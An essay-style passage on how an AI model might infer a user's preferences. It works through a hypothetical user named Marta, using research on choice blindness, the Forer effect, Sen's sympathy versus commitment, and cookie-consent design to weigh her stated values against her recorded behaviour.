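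There are better reasons not to give up on hypothetical questions. One group answered a hypothetical question about the mice and a different group faced the real choice, so the 18-point difference doesn't show that anybody said one thing and did another. In the real situation, 84% did the same thing, which left little variation for the dilemmas to predict. Each person also acted only once, and Fleeson's studies of daily behaviour suggest that a single act is a noisy measure of a person's tendencies. The dilemmas that failed to predict behaviour were about human lives, while the majority answer to the direct question about the mice at least matched what most people did. An assistant trying to predict whether Marta would give up her place in a queue should ask her about the queue, and treat her answer as provisional until she has faced that choice.

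### Agreeing with a description of oneself

The remaining check is to explain the model to Marta and ask whether it is right. She should have the last word on her own values, but her agreement may not show that the model is right, because people often accept inaccurate descriptions of themselves.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a trick questionnaire in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 passers-by to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. One version of a statement was that the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism, and another was that this should be forbidden. As people turned the pages, a patch of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so people now appeared to hold the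 opposite view. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their opinions.

Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Many then argued coherently for the position they had rejected a few minutes before. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

The experiment doesn't show that these people had no moral opinions. Nearly a third of them caught both changes. Others may have misread a sentence that differed by one word, or felt awkward about contradicting their own handwriting in front of a stranger. People can also argue for a view without being committed to it. Whatever the explanation, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on a person's agreement. If a passer-by will defend the opposite of her own answer when she sees it on paper, Marta may well defend whatever her assistant says about her.

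Vague descriptions make this worse. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality sketches based on a test. They all got the same text, largely from an astrology book, and rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Nearly everybody in Marta's queue would be pleased with the description "You care about fairness but can be flexible when someone needs help".

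A designer can make the check harder to pass. The description should include a claim Marta could reject, for example that she would give her slot to someone in pain but not to someone in a hurry. The assistant could also show her this profile next to Paolo's and ask which is hers. If she picks her own no more often than chance, her agreement is very weak evidence that the profile is accurate. She should know beforehand that one of the profiles is wrong, because people can come to believe a false description of themselves. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who accepted and explained a reversed version of their own political opinion shifted towards it, and that some of the shift remained a week later.

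Marta's agreement can also give the assistant permission to act, which behavioural data can't. If she understands a rule and adopts it, the assistant may follow it from then on, even if she rarely kept to it before, because her instruction is better authority than something the assistant has discovered about her. If she agreed to a vague summary while trying to get rid of a pop-up, she has hardly given an instruction, so her agreement authorises almost nothing.

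### Choosing what one does not prefer

If people's words are this unreliable, a designer might decide to trust only their choices. Economists have a tradition of doing this. Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference uses only people's choices, not questions about their state of mind.

Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that inferring a person's welfare from her choices conflates two motives, *sympathy* and *commitment*. She acts from sympathy when another person's suffering makes her feel worse. She acts from commitment when she acts because she thinks something is wrong, even though another option would leave her better off. Acting from sympathy in a sense serves her own welfare, but someone who acts from commitment may be choosing against hers, so her choice does not show what is best for her.

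Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair, though he admits he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have picked. Sen says this would be a good reply if the first boy would have picked the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then be happy for his friend. But if he would have picked it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, he has lost something, even though his choice would have been the same.

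The economist can answer that "preference" may cover everything that moves a person, including principles. The boy then prefers the small apple, all things considered, and his choice reveals that preference. This is a valid convention, and a model that uses it may predict his next choice perfectly well. But a designer can no longer tell from his preference what would make him better off, and one who forgets this will draw the wrong conclusions.

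Suppose Marta gives up her slot in the queue whenever she sees someone in pain. If she does this out of sympathy alone, an assistant could spare her the distress by booking appointments when there are no sick people in the waiting room, or even by never mentioning the man in the wheelchair. If she does it from commitment, hiding the man from her would be a betrayal. An assistant that assumed sympathy and one that assumed commitment would have learned from the same record, and both would have predicted every choice in it correctly.

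### One mismatch, four explanations

Suppose Marta tells her assistant that privacy matters to her. Over the past year, her browser recorded 300 requests to track her, and she accepted them all. The assistant's model of her preferences therefore implies that she doesn't mind tracking. At least four things could explain the conflict between the model and what she says.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence that would support it |
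|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | The software counted notices that she closed as acceptances, or she deletes all her cookies every evening | The raw log and her other privacy settings |
| Her statement is inaccurate | She said what sounded respectable, or was thinking of the police and not of advertisers | Her answers to questions that name a recipient and a purpose, and whether she ever gives anything up for privacy |
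| Her behaviour is constrained | Refusing takes four clicks, or the site won't open without consent | What she does when refusing is as easy as accepting |
| Her will is weak | She thinks she should refuse and easily could, but wants to get on with the article | Whether she regrets accepting, and whether she would arrange in advance to refuse |

*Weakness of will* here means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. It differs from constraint because the better option was available and would have required little sacrifice.

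Several of these things happen to real users. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomised the design of cookie notices. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards easier options, which supports constraint as an explanation. Many people dismissed the notices without choosing anything, so counting silence as consent will misrecord them. But even when the design didn't push people in either direction, they accepted all cookies more than half the time, so awkward buttons can't fully explain acceptance, at least across people in general.

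The assistant should check Marta's log first, because that requires nothing from her. If the 300 acceptances were really 40 acceptances and 260 closed windows, most of the mismatch disappears without any speculation about her character. The log could also explain the cookies. Someone who accepts every tracker and deletes them all at night has found a quick way to protect herself, which the model wrongly classified as indifference.

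If the acceptances are real, the assistant can pick sites that work whether or not Marta accepts, and for a few weeks replace their notices with its own, which puts "accept" and "refuse" side by side at the same size. If she starts refusing, her earlier behaviour was constrained and her statement was accurate.

If she goes on accepting, the assistant can ask her at a quiet moment whether she would like it to refuse tracking automatically from now on. If she says yes, and wishes she had refused before, her accepting looks like weakness of will, or at least habit. If she says no, "Privacy matters to me" may still be true, but the assistant has probably applied it to too many recipients. Asking about particular recipients and kinds of information may then show that she would hate her employer to see her searches but doesn't care what a shoe shop knows.

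None of these tests is conclusive. Marta might turn down the automatic setting because she expects it to break websites, which would again be a constraint. She might accept it out of a habit of agreeing with assistants. She might not know what trackers do, in which case none of the four explanations quite fits, and the assistant should explain trackers and see whether her choices change. The MIT results are a reason not to expect much change. More than one explanation can also be true, since a person may exaggerate how much she cares and still refuse more often when the button is easier to find.

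The assistant's response should depend on her answer. If refusing was too much trouble, it can make the four clicks for her. If she objects only to certain recipients, it should refuse only those. Weakness of will is the difficult case, because following her clicks helps her do what she thinks she shouldn't, while following her words overrules what she does every day. The fairest arrangement seems to be an automatic refusal that she chooses herself and can switch off at any site. How she uses that setting is also better evidence of her preferences than her responses to the 300 notices. If she leaves it on but occasionally overrides it for a newspaper she wants to support, the assistant learns what she values and where she makes exceptions. If she overrides it everywhere for a month, the assistant should stop treating her original statement as an instruction and ask her what she meant.
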